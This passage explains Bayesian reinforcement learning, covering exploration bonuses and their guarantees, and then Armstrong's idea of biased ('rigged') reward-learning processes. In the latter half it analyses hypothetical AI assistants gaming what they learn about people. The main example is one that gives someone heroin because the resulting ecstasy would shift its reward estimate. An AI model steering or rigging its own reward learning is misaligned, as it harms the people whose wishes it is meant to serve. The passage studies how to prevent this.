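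Another method, BAMCP, plans by simulating many possible futures. It draws one model from the posterior at the start of each simulation and uses it throughout. With enough simulations, it converges to the Bayes-optimal policy.

### Bonuses for uncertainty

The agent can plan with less computation by solving an ordinary decision problem at each step, using the mean model and adding a bonus to the reward of uncertain actions. It updates its belief after every step, then plans again as if that belief would never change. The bonus stands in for the value of what the agent could learn, which the plan otherwise ignores.

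Kolter and Ng (2009) use a bonus of β/(1 + n), where n is the number of times the agent has tried an action in a state, plus any starting counts. Their guarantee covers known rewards, and unknown transitions whose errors are independent between actions and states. With β = 2H², where H is the planning horizon, the agent's policy is within ε of the Bayes-optimal value on all but a limited number of steps. That number grows in proportion to

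|S||A|H⁶/ε² × log(|S||A|/δ),

where |A| is the number of actions and δ is the allowed probability that the guarantee fails. The version of the method with this guarantee stops updating its belief about an action after 4H³/ε observations, which is 40,000 for a horizon of 10 and an ε of 0.1.

Ghavamzadeh and colleagues point out that this agent may never find the policy that is best under the true model, and they cite a proof that any bonus that shrinks faster than 1/√n can fail this way. That isn't necessarily a fault if the goal is the highest average value under the prior, since the Bayes-optimal owner also leaves some options untried.

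Sorg and colleagues use a bonus based on the posterior's standard deviation instead of the number of tries:

bonus = β_R × (standard deviation of the mean reward) + β_P × √(sum of the variances of the next-state probabilities).

Basing the bonus on the posterior standard deviation lets the agent use what it knows about the structure of the problem. The second stall's reward has a posterior standard deviation of 1.1, so with β_R = 1 the stall looks worth −0.1 + 1.1 = 1 per day, and the owner opens it. After one day the owner knows the reward, and the bonus falls to zero. A bonus based on the number of tries would still be positive, even though a second day could reveal nothing new. If one action also provides evidence about another, Sorg's bonus can change for both.

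Sorg and colleagues' guarantee relies on Chebyshev's inequality, which implies that the true reward is within σ/√ρ of its posterior mean with probability at least 1 − ρ, where σ is the posterior standard deviation. Adding a bonus of that size makes the plan optimistic with high probability. An optimistic agent then either gets about as much reward as it expected or learns that its model was wrong. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − 4δ, the agent's policy is within 4ε of the best one for the true model on all but a limited number of steps. This standard is stricter than Kolter and Ng's because it compares the agent with one that already knows the true model.

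The limit grows only polynomially, but it can be enormous, and it depends on the prior. Sorg and colleagues give a formula for known rewards and an independent Dirichlet prior, which amounts to a separate set of starting counts for each action in each state. With five states, two actions, a discount factor of 0.9, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula requires about 130 trillion tries of each action in each state. If the agent knows that each action always has the same effect in a given state, one try is enough.

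The guarantee also limits only the number of bad steps, not how bad each one is. To apply it to the second stall with δ = 0.05, the owner would have to multiply the standard deviation by 12.6. The owner would then open the stall even if its chance of earning money were only 0.2%, although trying it is worthwhile only above 11%. Here the mistake leads to at most one bad day. But the proof compares policies from the agent's current state, so an agent that has fallen into a pit can still satisfy the guarantee by doing as well as possible inside the pit. In one of the test problems that Sorg and colleagues use, too much exploration can similarly kill the agent. They report that their bonus did well against other methods there, which they attribute to its use of prior knowledge.

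### Actions that influence what the agent learns

Opening the stall reveals a reward that was already fixed, but an agent that learns its reward from people may be able to influence what it learns. In *Why we want unbiased learning processes*, Stuart Armstrong defines a learning process as a rule that assigns probabilities to the possible rewards after each history of actions and observations. The process is unbiased if the expected final probability of every reward is the same whichever policy the agent follows, and biased otherwise. This differs from both earlier meanings of "unbiased", and Armstrong later called this kind of bias "rigging".

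A comment on the post describes an assistant that can either give someone heroin or ask first. The designers have made sure that asking always has the higher reward. If the assistant gives the drug, it will see a look of ecstasy and conclude that the person likes heroin. If it asks, the person will say no, and it will conclude that the person doesn't like heroin.

| Action | Reward if the assistant concludes that the person likes heroin | Reward if it concludes the opposite |
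|---|---|---|
| Give heroin | 5 | −1 |
| Ask first | 7 | 1 |

Asking is better than giving the drug by 2 in both columns. But the assistant expects to end up in the first column if it gives the drug and in the second if it asks, so it compares 5 for giving the drug with 1 for asking, and gives the drug. Armstrong shows that an agent with a biased learning process can in this way choose an action that is worse than another under every possible reward.

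Correct Bayesian updating prevents this if the agent's policy has no effect on which reward is correct. For any policy, averaging the posterior probability of a reward R over the possible histories h gives

sum over h of P(h | policy) × P(R | h, policy) = P(R).

Each term on the left is the probability that both R and h occur, so summing over all histories gives the prior probability of R. An observation can raise the probability of R only if other possible observations would lower it.

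Suppose the assistant initially considers the two columns equally likely and knows that heroin produces ecstasy whether or not the person wanted it. The look of ecstasy is not evidence of what the person wanted, so the probabilities stay at one half. Giving the drug is worth ½ × 5 + ½ × (−1) = 2 and asking is worth ½ × 7 + ½ × 1 = 4, so the assistant asks. The biased assistant went wrong by using two inconsistent models: it predicted ecstasy either way, but learned as if ecstasy were a sign of what the person wanted.

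The protection depends on what the designers mean by the correct reward. One objection in the discussion is that designers want an AI to follow what a person says, and the AI can influence what the person says. If the designers define the correct reward as whatever the person ends up approving, the policy affects P(R), and Bayes' rule can't keep P(R) fixed. The designers could instead treat the approval as evidence of what the person wanted beforehand. They would then need a model of how people respond to pressure and deception, and an error in that model could mislead the AI about the person's wishes.

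An unbiased process can still be a bad one. Suppose a person will decide in an hour whether a robot should cook or tidy, with each choice equally likely. The robot could toss a coin now, set its own reward by the result, and start work an hour early. The expected probability of each reward is still one half, so the process is unbiased by Armstrong's definition, but half the time the robot does the wrong job. A robot that was trying to discover what the person wants would gain nothing from the toss, because it is not evidence about the person's wishes.

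### Acting on the current estimate

As a remedy, the comment with the heroin example also proposes that the agent choose each action by its current estimate of the reward, or by the current mean reward, and update only after seeing the result. In the example, the assistant would compare 2 with 4 and ask. The commenter suggests that such an agent could be safe even if its learning process were biased.

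An agent that acts on its current reward estimate has no incentive to steer the learning process, but it can still distort that process by accident, because the estimate depends on its own earlier actions. For example, an assistant that gave someone a drug for an unrelated reason could misread the person's response, raise its estimate of how much they like the drug, and then give them more.

The remedy also removes the incentive to learn. Suppose an adviser would tell the stall owner, for a fee of 0.1, whether the second stall will earn money. An owner who judges every plan by the current mean reward sees no benefit to offset the fee, because she assumes the mean will still be −0.1 after the adviser answers. A Bayes-adaptive owner values the advice at ½ × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9 and pays for it. She also has no reason to bribe the adviser to call the stall profitable, because a bribed answer would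 carry no information and the stall would lose money just as often.
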